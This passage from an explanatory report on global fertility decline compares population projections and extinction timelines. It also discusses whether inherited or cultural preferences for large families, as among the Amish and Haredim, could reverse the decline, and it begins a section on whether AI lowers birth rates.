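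The UN's critics also reject its assumption that very low fertility will partly recover. South Korea's total fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman in 2023, and the UN expects it to reach 1.30 by 2100. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's projections with those of a neural network trained on past fertility, for 44 populations that now have fewer than 1.5 children per woman. The UN expects 35 of them to be below 1.5 in 2038, while the network's forecast puts all 44 below that level. The network still predicts a small average rise in these populations, so it does not support the idea that fertility will fall everywhere with no lower limit.

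The UN's low projection, which eventually assumes half a child fewer per woman than its central one, has the population peaking around 2053 at about 8.95 billion. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect almost exactly the same peak, so an early peak was within the range the UN considered. None of these projections comes near extinction by 2100.

### A decline in poor countries too

Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate, according to Al-Ahed News, that in 2025 Brazil had 1.52 children per woman, Iran 1.35, Colombia 1.01 and Thailand 0.87. The United States now has a higher rate than any of these countries, and a higher rate than Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Tunisia or Turkey. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) also find, in *Demographic Transitions*, that countries that started late moved from high to low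 birth and death rates much faster than those that started early. Births in poor countries can therefore offset low fertility elsewhere less than once seemed likely.

To find out how far countries are moving together, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to data for 236 countries and territories since 1950. A model of this kind splits fertility into three parts:

f(i,t) = T(i,t) + λ(i)F(t) + e(i,t)

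Here f(i,t) is fertility in country i in year t. F(t) is a factor common to all countries, and λ(i) measures how strongly country i responds to it. T(i,t) is the country's own trend, and e(i,t) is the remainder. For example, if F(t) falls by one unit, fertility falls by half a child in a country where λ is 0.5 and by a whole child where λ is 1.

The common factor peaked in 1978 and has declined since. *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that birth control may have something to do with this. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that country-specific trends now drive the fall in fertility. Of the 236 trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off.

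If nearly all of the 219 countries have a downward trend of their own, many of those trends probably share a cause. The model assigns the decline to individual countries because it separates movements by their pattern, and it cannot identify causes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick favour a very general cause, which they call modernity. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde describes it as a way of life that makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third.

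Fertility cannot keep falling at its past rate. Al-Ahed News reports that countries have lost an average of 0.062 births per woman each year. At that rate, Thailand would go from 0.87 children per woman to zero in 14 years. Since fertility cannot be negative, every decline has to level off, and a model fitted to past data cannot predict where. Much of the early data is also estimated, because many poor countries had no reliable birth registration in 1950.

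### One year's births and a lifetime's

The TFR is calculated from a single year's births, so it can change when women have children earlier or later, even if they have just as many over their lives. Cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, avoids this problem and determines how large the next generation will be.

While women are postponing births, the total fertility rate (TFR) is lower than the average number of children they will eventually have. Demographers call this a tempo effect. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but the average age of mothers rises by one year every decade. Each decade then contains only nine years' worth of births, because women have put off the rest, and the TFR is 1.8. When the average age stops rising, the TFR returns to 2, and newspapers may report a recovery even though women are not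 having more children over their lifetimes.

Government policy can also shift births earlier. If a government offers a large payment for babies born in the next three years, couples who wanted a child anyway may have it sooner, so births rise during those years and fall afterwards. Geruso and Spears argue that policies to encourage births can change the annual figures a good deal without much changing the number of children women have over their lives. Annual figures can therefore exaggerate both how low fertility is and how well a policy has worked.

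Cohort figures also show the decline. Geruso and Spears find that cohort fertility has fallen both because more women remain childless and because mothers have smaller families. It has not recovered where it has become low. Spears and colleagues use the Human Fertility Database, a collection of birth statistics from countries with good records, to show that cohort fertility fell below 1.9 in 27 countries among women born since 1950 and has not risen to 2 again in any of them.

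The record of these 27 countries is the best evidence that low fertility can last, but it covers only about one generation, women born between 1950 and about 1980. Younger women have not yet finished having children. The countries are also not independent tests, since many have similar economies and went through similar social changes. Their history makes a recovery in the next few decades less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about the year 2300. Geruso and Spears claim only that persistent low fertility is a likely future.

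Cohort fertility, however, can't be fully measured until women finish having children, so nobody will know the final figure for women born in 2000 until about 2050. Very low TFRs in Thailand and Colombia could partly reflect postponed births, but it will take decades to find out how many of those births women eventually have.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound in fertility as people stop postponing births. They guess that fertility will stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will reach 1.8. On whether fertility will recover, they write "We do not know", and they add that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter everything.

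They also argue that cohort fertility can drop a long way without any great change in behaviour. CHIP retells their example of 100 women:

| Number of children | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average per woman | 1.8 | 1.3 |

According to CHIP, when the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman, 76 out of 100 women behave just as before. That is possible, but the 100 women have 50 fewer children in total, so the other 24 must each have about two fewer. If the women who change each have one fewer child instead, which seems a more natural reading of a small change, 50 of the 100 have to change. The fall is easier than it sounds, because it doesn't require a mass movement to give up large families or remain childless, but it still takes a considerable change in how people live.

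### How demographers project a population

A projection is a calculation of what will happen if birth and death rates follow a chosen path. Demographers usually make it with the cohort-component method, which works as follows:

1. Divide the population by sex and into age groups, usually of five years.
2. Multiply each group by the share of its members who will survive the next five years, and move the survivors up one group.
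3. Multiply the number of women in each childbearing group by the birth rate at that age, and add up the births.
4. Divide the births into boys and girls, subtract those who die as infants, and put the rest into the youngest group.
5. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants, if the projection is for a single country.
6. Repeat for the next five years.

Step 2 is quite reliable for the near future, because everyone who will be 30 in 2050 is already alive and death rates change slowly. The method's weakness is step 3, particularly once the projection reaches mothers who have not yet been born. After a century, the projected population depends almost entirely on the birth rates the demographer chose.

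Swanson and Tayman use a simpler version called the Hamilton-Perry method. They measure survival by comparing the size of an age group at one date with that of the same group five years later. They replace birth rates at each age with the child-adult ratio, the number of children under 5 divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44.

In Swanson and Tayman's data, there were 646 million children under 5 and 3.54 billion people aged 15 to 44 in 2024, a ratio of 0.183. Survival rates imply that 3.65 billion people will be aged 15 to 44 in 2029. If the ratio stays the same, there will be 667 million children under 5 that year. If it falls by 7.5 per cent, as Swanson and Tayman assume, there will be 617 million. The difference of 50 million is small relative to a world population of 8 billion, but it also means fewer parents later, and the next five-year step starts from a lower ratio.

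### A billion people in 2340, or none in 2394

Spears and colleagues and Swanson and Tayman use almost the same bookkeeping. Their results differ enormously because they make different assumptions about fertility.

Spears and colleagues follow the UN's central projection until 2100. After that, they assume each country's birth rates rise or fall by 3 per cent every five years until they reach a chosen long-run level, where they stay. They also assume life expectancy rises to 100 years. If the world settles at 1.2 children per woman, roughly the present level in East Asia, the population drops to 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. At 1.5, roughly the European level, it reaches 1 billion around 2400 and 500 million around 2470.

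When Spears and colleagues raised life expectancy to 120 years in their population projections, the results stayed very similar, because most of the extra years come after the age at which people have children. Longer lives make the population larger at any given moment, but each generation is still smaller than the last.

They also calculated what would happen if fertility later returned to replacement. The population would stop shrinking but would not return to its old size, because replacement fertility only keeps a population's size constant. The later the return, the smaller the final population. It settles at around 8 billion if the return begins in 2125, but may settle at only 2 to 4 billion if the return begins in 2175, depending on how low fertility was in the meantime. With fertility at 1.66 before the return, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 per cent smaller,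 and a delay of 30 years makes it about 19 per cent smaller.

If fertility recovered late, humanity would survive with a much smaller population. Returning to 8 billion would require fertility above replacement for some time. That is arithmetically possible, although Spears and colleagues do not include such a rebound among their scenarios.

If fertility never recovers, about 30 billion more people will be born in addition to the 120 billion born so far, which means four-fifths of all human births have already happened. *TikTok вместо секс?* reports that Fernández-Villaverde told a German newspaper that the path leads from eight billion people to zero, not to six billion. He is right that fertility below replacement cannot sustain a stable population in the long run, but the decline may take a very long time. Spears and colleagues do not predict that the population will reach zero, and they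 warn that no formal method can accurately predict what would happen once it had become small.

Swanson and Tayman do go all the way to zero, because they let the child-adult ratio keep falling by 7.5 per cent every five years. At that pace it halves about every 44 years. Applying the same decline to a TFR of 2.25 gives a rough idea of what it means for families:

| Year | Equivalent TFR | Projected population |
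|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.25 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 1.03 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 0.47 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 0.22 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 0.10 | 16.7 million |
| 2274 | 0.05 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | births have ended | 1,694 |
| 2394 | births have ended | 0 |

For the first 50 years, population momentum keeps the total population almost steady while births fall sharply. From about 2100, the projection requires the whole world to have fewer children per woman than South Korea had in 2023. Swanson and Tayman do not explain why fertility would fall so low. They consider a return above replacement implausible. That may be right for the next few decades, but fertility can stay below replacement without falling close to 0.10.

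Swanson and Tayman got a similar result when they repeated the calculation with UN figures, which moved the projected date of extinction from 2394 to 2430. Any similar rate of decline, continued indefinitely, will produce an extinction date in the next few centuries.

The 7.5 per cent fall also partly reflects a change in the age structure. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of people aged 35 to 44, who have relatively few children, grew by 8.7 per cent, while the number aged 20 to 34, who have most of them, hardly changed. If one uses Swanson and Tayman's data but divides the number of small children by the number of people aged 20 to 34, the ratio falls by only 4.4 per cent. They mention this kind of distortion but call it a fine point that does not substantively affect the projections. Over a century it does affect them, because a TFR of 2.25 that fell by 4.4 per cent every five years would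 be about 0.9 in 2124, almost twice the value in the table. Spears and colleagues say that the world TFR fell by about 7 per cent between 2017 and 2022, so 7.5 per cent is plausible for a single five-year period, and the problem is applying it 74 times in a row.

Treating the world as one population also makes projected extinction come sooner. Suppose two regions start with equal numbers of adults and equal fertility, but fertility falls by 12 per cent every five years in one and by 3 per cent in the other. If the average decline of 7.5 per cent is applied to the whole world, fertility after two centuries is 4 per cent of its original level. If the regions are projected separately, fertility in the slower-declining region is still 30 per cent of its original level. Nearly all children would be born in that region, so it would increasingly determine the world's fertility, and the date of extinction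 would depend on how long its population lasted.

With constant fertility, extinction takes much longer. Once population momentum has run out, and with generations of 30 years,

years needed = 30 × ln(N₀/N₁) / ln(2.1/TFR)

where N₀ is the population at the start, N₁ is the population at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. At a TFR of 1.5, each generation is 71 per cent as large as the one before. It takes about 40 generations, or 1,200 years, for 8 billion people to become 10,000.

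| Constant TFR | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years from 8 billion to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 2,600 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1,200 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 730 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 420 |

Even if women had 0.8 children each on average, about the present South Korean level, the human population would take longer to fall to 10,000 than it takes to reach zero in Swanson and Tayman's projection.

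### Where the figure of 2.7 comes from

In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, published in PLOS One in 2025, Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues concluded that people need 2.7 children per woman to avoid extinction. They allowed for chance differences between families, including deaths before adulthood, uneven numbers of boys and girls, and adults who never have children. A country with 2.5 children per woman is below this threshold but still growing, because replacement fertility is about 2.1.

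Averages leave out chance, which can end a small population or a single family line. Suppose women have one surviving daughter on average, so that the population exactly replaces itself, but the number varies at random from woman to woman. About 37 per cent of women would have no surviving daughter, and their mother-to-daughter line would end at once. If this continued for ever, every line starting from a single woman would eventually end.

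The population can meanwhile stay almost the same size, because other women have two or three daughters. Among a billion women, random variation would typically change the size of the next generation by about 32,000, or 0.003 per cent, because some families' bad luck offsets others' good luck. With only ten women, the typical change would be about three, or 32 per cent, and a run of bad luck can easily leave them with no descendants.

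The effect of numbers is even clearer if fertility is slightly above replacement, say 2.12 instead of 2.1. Under the same simple assumptions, one can calculate the chance that every female line in the population eventually ends:

| Women at the start | Chance that all their female lines end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

A population of 1,000 women is practically safe from dying out by chance if they have only 1 per cent more children than replacement requires. A single woman's female line, however, has less than an even chance of lasting for ever even at 2.7 children per woman. The fertility needed to avoid extinction by chance therefore depends on the size of the group, and for billions of people it is barely above the ordinary replacement level.

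The calculation assumes that one family's luck does not affect another's. Wars, epidemics and famines break that assumption because they can hit everyone at once, and they can threaten populations of any size. But a gradual phase-out is supposed to happen without such catastrophes. Random differences between families would matter only at the end of a phase-out, after centuries of low fertility had reduced humanity to a few isolated groups.

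### Whether low fertility has to be harmful

A shrinking population could do great harm long before it disappeared. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect slower economic growth and worry that smaller generations will produce fewer scientists and entrepreneurs. Spears and colleagues calculate that, at a long-run total fertility rate of 1.2, there would be 150 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. A small number of workers would have to pay for pensions, medical care and public debts.

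The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois argued in 2026 that persistent low fertility need not be harmful. Spears and colleagues cite earlier work on China in which Lutz, Marois and Stuart Gietel-Basten made a similar case, pointing out that better education and changes in the labour market can soften the effects of ageing. The number of workers is a poor measure of what a society can afford if each generation is better educated than the last. If 100 workers produce one unit each, and their 70 successors produce 1.6 units each, total output rises from 100 to 112. More people may also work past 65 if they are healthy and their jobs are less physically demanding.

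Japan's record gives this argument some support. CHIP reports that the Japanese economy grew by only 0.79 per cent a year between 1991 and 2023, compared with 2.60 per cent in the United States. But growth per working-age adult was 1.33 per cent in Japan and 1.73 per cent in the United States, so most of the gap reflects Japan's shrinking workforce. Smaller generations can also mean cheaper housing, less pollution and more money for each child's education. Part of the fall in births comes from fewer unwanted teenage pregnancies, a change that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do not regard as a loss.

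But public debt does not shrink with the population, and a government has to pay its soldiers and pensioners out of total output, however much each worker produces. Spears and colleagues add that some personal care may have no good substitute. Much also depends on how low fertility falls. At 1.8 children per woman, each generation is 14 per cent smaller than the last, which gives schools, cities and pension systems decades to adapt. At 0.8, each generation is less than half the size of the last, and Japan's experience is a poor guide to a decline that steep.

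A population decline can end in extinction if nobody reverses it, even if it is harmless for a very long time. It can also cause great hardship without endangering the species. If the world settled at 1.5 children per woman, the population would fall to about 1 billion around 2400, roughly its size in 1800, and people would still have most of a thousand years to start having larger families before dying out.

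## Models of whether fertility would recover

The main theoretical objection to a demographic phase-out is that low fertility would tend to correct itself, even without any policy or campaign. People with many children leave more descendants than people with few, and if those descendants also tend to have many children, the average family will grow.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula:

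R = h²S

The response, R, is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that is statistically attributable to genetic differences. The selection differential, S, is the gap between the trait's average among all adults and its average among parents, counting each parent once per child.

For family size, the selection differential S equals the variance divided by the mean. If half of all women have four children and half have none, the mean is two, but every child grows up in a family with four children, so S is two children. If every woman has exactly two children, S is zero and selection does not change family size.

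Suppose the mean is 1.8 children, the variance is 1.44 and heritability is 0.3. Then

S = 1.44 / 1.8 = 0.8

R = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The next generation would have 2.04 children on average, and the one after that would be above replacement. But if cultural change meanwhile led everyone to have 0.24 fewer children, the average would stay at 1.8. Selection would continue, but it wouldn't be visible in the birth statistics.

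The figure of 0.3 comes from *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019), which reviewed twin and family studies and took the midpoint of the range most of them found, 0.2 to 0.4. The statistician Ronald Fisher made one of the earliest estimates in 1930. He found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had, which implies a heritability of about 0.4, since a daughter gets only half her genes from her mother. Other estimates are lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that found about 0.15, which would halve the response.

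Among Danish twins, the heritability of family size was close to zero before the country's birth rate fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) likewise reports that the link between parents' and children's family sizes was negligible in most populations without birth control and emerged as fertility declined. A likely reason is that contraception let people choose how many children to have, and their preferences differ partly for genetic reasons.

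This also answers an objection in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, which argues that modern life has "obliterated" selection for high fertility. A couple physically capable of having 15 children may choose to have none, while a couple who cannot conceive unaided may have three with medical help. This is a good argument that selection no longer favors the physical ability to have many children. But if couples have the number of children they want, selection acts on the desire for children instead.

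### Collins and Page's projection

The United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has finished falling, it fluctuates around a long-run average. Collins and Page kept the rest of the UN's method but replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation. They treated a generation as six steps of five years and applied a sixth of the generation's response to selection at each step.

| | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
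|---|---|---|
| World TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The results for Africa hardly differ, because most African countries had not yet reached the stage at which the new assumption applies.

Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance always equals the mean, rather than using real data on how much they vary. The selection differential is therefore always one child, and fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation in every low-fertility country, however low it starts. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* describes this shortcut as regrettable but cites research showing that the Poisson distribution fits family sizes well. It does not always fit.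 In Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's hypothetical example of 100 women averaging 1.8 children, 60 have exactly two, so the variance is only 0.96 and the response is 0.16 children per generation.

Even weak selection for higher fertility would prevent extinction if nothing opposed it. If worldwide fertility started at 0.8 children per woman, about the present South Korean level, and rose by 0.24 per generation, it would pass replacement level after six generations, or 180 years. Each generation would by then be about 7 per cent of its original size, and a population of eight billion would have fallen to about 530 million. If fertility rose half as fast, recovery would take 330 years and the population would fall to about 60 million, still far more than the species needs to survive. For low fertility to phase out humans, cultural pressure would therefore have to keep cancelling the effect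 of selection for many centuries.

### Why selection has not yet raised birth rates

So far, that pressure has been much stronger than selection. Since 1950, world fertility has fallen by more than one child per 30-year generation, over four times the response in the example above. This fall cannot continue for long, but it shows that culture can easily outweigh inheritance for a few generations.

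Forecasts of a recovery have done badly. In an earlier paper, Collins and Oliver Richards argued that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad increase to above replacement, as Collins explained in *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* in First Things, but no such increase followed. World fertility has also already fallen to about 2.2, a level Collins and Page did not expect until the end of the century. Much of this error comes from the UN method they started with, which projected a slower fall in births in poor countries, so it doesn't clearly show how well the part they added works.

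In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson is suspicious of the idea that selection will reverse the fertility decline now, since it did not do so over the past few centuries or rescue the declining Greek and Roman empires. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper replied under the post that anyone who expects a permanent decline has to explain how culture could keep counteracting an effect that accumulates over time.

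Martin Kolk and two colleagues offered one possible explanation in 2014. In their model, children inherit a preference for large or small families but can copy their way of life from other people. Average fertility falls when a new way of life with few children spreads quickly, then rises again once the people who resist it have multiplied enough. But fertility can stay low if such ways of life keep appearing. Collins and Page agree, and suggest that robotics, AI and very attractive virtual reality could keep it low in future. They argue that each new influence would have to differ in kind from earlier ones. The growing part of the population descends from people who kept having children despite contraception, careers and rising incomes, so more of the same might have little effect on these descendants.

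Tom Vogl, an economist at the University of California San Diego, has measured how much transmission has actually affected average fertility. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) used surveys of about 580,000 women in 40 developing countries. He compared their average number of children with what it would have been if women from large families had not been over-represented. The difference is approximately

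b × variance / mean

where b is the number of extra children a woman has for each extra sibling, and the variance and mean are those of family size in her parents' generation. This is the breeder's equation with b in place of heritability, and it counts everything that daughters take from their families, including religion and schooling as well as genes.

Where total fertility was below three children per woman, transmission raised it by 4 per cent on average, and by 6 to 10 per cent in the most pronounced cases. Vogl calls this effect small but systematic. At a total fertility of 2.5, a 4 per cent increase is about 0.1 children per woman, a third of what Collins and Page's model adds in each generation.

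The effect of growing up in a large family also changed over time. In Bolivia, women born between 1945 and 1954 who came from large families had no more children by age 25 than those from small families. Among women born between 1975 and 1983, each extra sibling was associated with 0.08 more children by that age. The older women's parents often had large families because they were better off, and they sent their daughters to school, which led the daughters to have fewer children. Later, large families were associated with less schooling, and the number of children daughters had followed their mothers' more closely. Transmission of family size may therefore grow stronger as fertility falls, but it can also fail when society changes fastest.

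### Keeping the children

A recovery does not require the whole population to change, because a single group that keeps growing would eventually outnumber everyone else. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that large families alone do not make a group grow. If nobody joins from outside, it grows only when

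p × F > 1

where F is the number of daughters per woman, with one as replacement, and p is the share of daughters who go on to live as their mothers did.

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. Eighty per cent of the first group's daughters stay in it, and 25 per cent of the other women's daughters join it. The population shrinks for ever, even though daughters clearly resemble their mothers in fertility and one group is above replacement.

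The population in this example shrinks very slowly, though. Its long-run decline is about 1.3 per cent per generation, so it would take some 1,500 years to halve. If 82 per cent of daughters stayed instead of 80, it would grow. Arenberg and colleagues have proved that transmission does not guarantee a recovery, as their title states, but they have not proved that a recovery is unlikely. Its likelihood depends on how many children real groups have and how many of those children stay.

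The evidence on the number of children weighs against a recovery. In a sample of 48 developing countries with about 60 per cent of the world's births, the number of children women had had by the age of 30 was falling from one generation to the next in all but two. It was also falling in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. Religious groups also retained members poorly, as the share of Americans who called themselves religious dropped from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

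A hypothetical example shows how much depends on retention. Suppose a population of eight billion shrinks by 30 per cent per generation, while a separate group of 10 million averages 5.25 children per woman, two and a half times the replacement rate. If 80 per cent of those children stay in the group, it doubles every generation (2.5 × 0.8 = 2).

| Years from now | Majority | Growing group | Total |
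|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 10 million | 8.0 billion |
| 90 | 2.7 billion | 80 million | 2.8 billion |
| 150 | 1.3 billion | 320 million | 1.7 billion |
| 180 | 940 million | 640 million | 1.6 billion |
| 210 | 660 million | 1.3 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 240 | 460 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 billion |

The two groups reach equal size after about 190 years, at roughly 0.8 billion each. If people who leave the growing group join the majority and have equally small families, this happens about 15 years later. For the first century the growing group makes almost no difference to the total, so world figures alone would show a steady decline.

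If only 40 per cent of the children stay, the group stops growing (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). If 36 per cent stay, it shrinks by 10 per cent per generation, and the whole population eventually dwindles, even though women in the group still have more than five children each.

### The Amish and the Haredim

At least two real groups easily meet the condition now. One is the Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of technology. Steve Nolt, who directs the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, told WYSU (2024) that Amish families average six to seven children and that nearly 90 per cent of the children join the church as adults. With 6.5 children per family, the Amish would keep growing even if two-thirds of their children left.

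The Amish population passed 400,000 in 2025, having grown by more than 130 per cent since 2000, or doubled about every 20 years, according to Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025). Retention has also risen over the past century, according to a case study cited in The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*. Gregory Cochran, a physicist by training, and the anthropologist Henry Harpending suggest that this rise is a result of selection, because in each generation the people least suited to Amish life leave and take their genes with them. The outside world may also have become less attractive to young Amish people.

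The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a larger group, with about 1.45 million members in Israel. They make up 14.3 per cent of the country's population, and 57 per cent of them are under 20, according to an Israel National News report on the Israel Democracy Institute's 2025 yearbook. The institute expects almost one in four Israelis to be Haredi by 2050 (Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*).

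Haredi fertility is falling, however. Ynet's *Israel’s high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* gives official figures of 7.2 children per woman in 2000 and 6.5 in 2022, and a rival estimate of 6.2 based on birth records. All Israel News calls 6.2 the lowest level in nearly 40 years and attributes the decline to housing pressure, living costs, greater attention to women's well-being and more university education. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects 4.3 by the end of the 2030s. At that level the Haredi population would still grow if just over half of its children stayed Haredi, but a fall from 7.2 to 4.3 in 40 years would match the pattern that Arenberg and colleagues found almost everywhere else.

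Most other religious groups that were expected to sustain high fertility have not done so. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews a 2010 book in which the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted that religious groups with large families would gain ground. In the United States, both fertility and retention have since fallen among evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons. The post also notes that religious French families had more children than secular ones for centuries while France became steadily more secular. The Amish and the Haredim are the remaining exceptions, and nobody knows whether they are fundamentally different from the other groups or will just change later.

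### Hanson's insular heirs

Hanson doubts that genes will reverse the decline soon, but expects groups like these to do it eventually. He sets out the case most fully in *Bow To Our Future Overlords*:

1. As the population falls, the world economy will shrink and innovation will almost stop, because there will be fewer and older people to produce new ideas.
2. Groups that reject new technology will then no longer pay much of a price for doing so.
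3. World culture discourages large families, and only groups that cut themselves off from it can resist its influence.
4. The few groups that manage this will go on doubling until they make up most of humanity.

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects the economic decline to start in about 40 years and last several centuries. He compares the heirs to the Christians of the Roman Empire, who he says came to dominate it by having more children.

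The third step is the most original. Hanson argues that a country which adopted a policy or custom that encouraged births, the usual proposal for raising birth rates, would probably lose it again, because national cultures have been converging for centuries. This fits the Indian and American data, in which very different groups all moved the same way. The first step is weaker, since AI could do the work of the missing researchers. Hanson allows for this but calls it an "off chance" that human-level AI will arrive before the decline, which looks less plausible as AI does more research. However, the fourth step could happen without the first, since the Amish have doubled every 20 years throughout a century of very fast innovation.

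Inheritance by insular groups is only one of the outcomes in Hanson's *16 Fertility Scenarios*, which can be grouped by what changes:

| What changes | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Hardship returns | Poverty; a big war |
| Wealth or technology | Much greater wealth; healthy parenthood at older ages; frozen eggs; robot nannies; parenting as the last job left to people |
| Selection | Genes that favour larger families; insular subcultures |
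| Mainstream customs | Raising children in large institutions; a decade of youth kept free of career training; traditional gender roles |
| Public and private finance | Very large subsidies; parents selling investors a share of their children's future income |
| No recovery | Extinction; most people becoming brain emulations |

Humans go extinct only if none of the other scenarios happens in time. Several of the scenarios depend on technology that must be developed before the economy starts shrinking, because Hanson thinks nobody will develop it after that. Only the last scenario involves a successor. In it, people copy their minds into computers, and few of the copies care whether the remaining humans die out.

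A reader of Hanson's blog objected that small farming communities cannot grow to fill a continent. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 400 million of them in 200 years, but they would run out of farmland long before that and have to move to towns, where they would meet the culture that lowers fertility. The evidence partly supports this. Farmland is already becoming harder for the Amish to afford. A study described in The American Spectator looked for signs of birth control among speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the usual Amish language. It found none among those who lived on farms without phones, but modest signs from the late thirties onwards among the speakers as a whole. The Haredim, however, already live in cities and still have more than six children per woman.

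Fertility among Israel's Haredi Jews, who live mostly in cities, fell after the government cut child allowances in the early 2000s. This suggests that their large families depend partly on other people's taxes. As the Haredi share of the population grows, the rest of the country will be less able to pay for that support.

*I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, argues that such groups maintain high fertility by keeping women at home and poorly educated. If so, their fertility should fall sharply once women take jobs. But Haredi fertility fell only from 7.2 to 6.5 children per woman while the share of Haredi women in work rose from 47 to 81 per cent. This suggests that jobs alone do not end large families, although higher education may have a stronger effect.

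Hanson warns that the majority civilisation, declining but still powerful, might also force insular groups to adopt its schools and customs, and so bring their fertility down to its own level. He thinks doing this consistently would raise the risk of extinction. Governments could impose these changes for ordinary reasons, such as wanting Haredi boys to learn mathematics, without intending to affect births.

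### Who would inherit the world

If fertility recovered through selection, humanity would have changed, but AI would not have replaced it. Under Collins and Page's model, people would on average want children somewhat more. Hanson speculates that they might also care less about status and conformity. Existing traits become more or less common within a species all the time. These changes would not amount to pseudoextinction, because people born in 2400 would still be able to interbreed with people born today.

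Recovery through an insular group would change much more. Almost all Amish people descend from about 200 founders in the 18th century, so if only their descendants remained, most family lines now alive would have ended. Those descendants might abandon much of today's science, art and politics, and Hanson expects them to reject many modern values and inventions. Someone who cares mainly about modern civilisation could reasonably regard this as a disaster. But it is nearly the opposite of van der Erve's prediction, because the remaining population would come from the people who had done most to keep technology from reshaping their lives.

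The size of the recovered population would depend on how long the decline had lasted, as Spears and colleagues found for a return to replacement fertility. The recovery might also be temporary. Hanson expects the new majority's culture to drift too, unless it limits change better than ours does, and large families could then go out of fashion again.

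## Whether AI is lowering birth rates

Collins and Page suggested that selection for larger families might fail if robotics, AI and virtual reality kept giving people new reasons not to have children. AI can have this effect only if it lowers births. Economists have studied how phones, broadband and factory robots affect births, but none of the studies below covers chatbots, AI companions or other generative AI (systems that produce text, images or speech), so they apply to AI only by analogy.

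### The decline came first

Birth rates have been falling for centuries, and some of the steepest drops came well before smartphones, as Brown (2026) points out in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up*. Brown gives these total fertility rates:

| Country | Before smartphones | Since |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4.5 (1971) to 1.5 (1987) | 1.3 (2007) to 0.7 (2024) |
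| United Kingdom | 2.9 (1964) to 1.7 (1977) | 1.4 in the latest data |
| Italy | 2.4 (1971) to 1.2 (1995) | 1.4, then lower from 2017 |
| Japan | 2.2 (1971) to 1.3 (2005) | 1.4 (2008) to 1.1 (2024) |

Generative AI did not start the fall in birth rates or bring them to their present low, though it could prolong the decline. South Korea's fertility rate was already 0.72 children per woman in 2023, and most babies born that year were conceived before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

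Some newer cause may also be contributing, however. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that in 2001 he would have guessed that Colombia's fertility rate in 2026 would be 1.7 or 1.8 children per woman. It is about 1.1. Contraception, service jobs and women's education can explain a fall from seven children to two, but the United States already had all of these in 2000, when its rate was about 1.9, and it has since dropped to 1.57.

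Fernández-Villaverde's own list of causes starts with social norms, which he thinks phones and social media have changed worldwide. He then lists service jobs, longer education and housing costs. Thompson also mentions a Chinese survey in which the share of young women with no desire for children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. Social media companies use machine learning to choose what people see, so in a broad sense AI may have contributed to this change. The survey can't show whether it did, since much else in China changed over those 11 years.

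### Smartphones and the iPhone study

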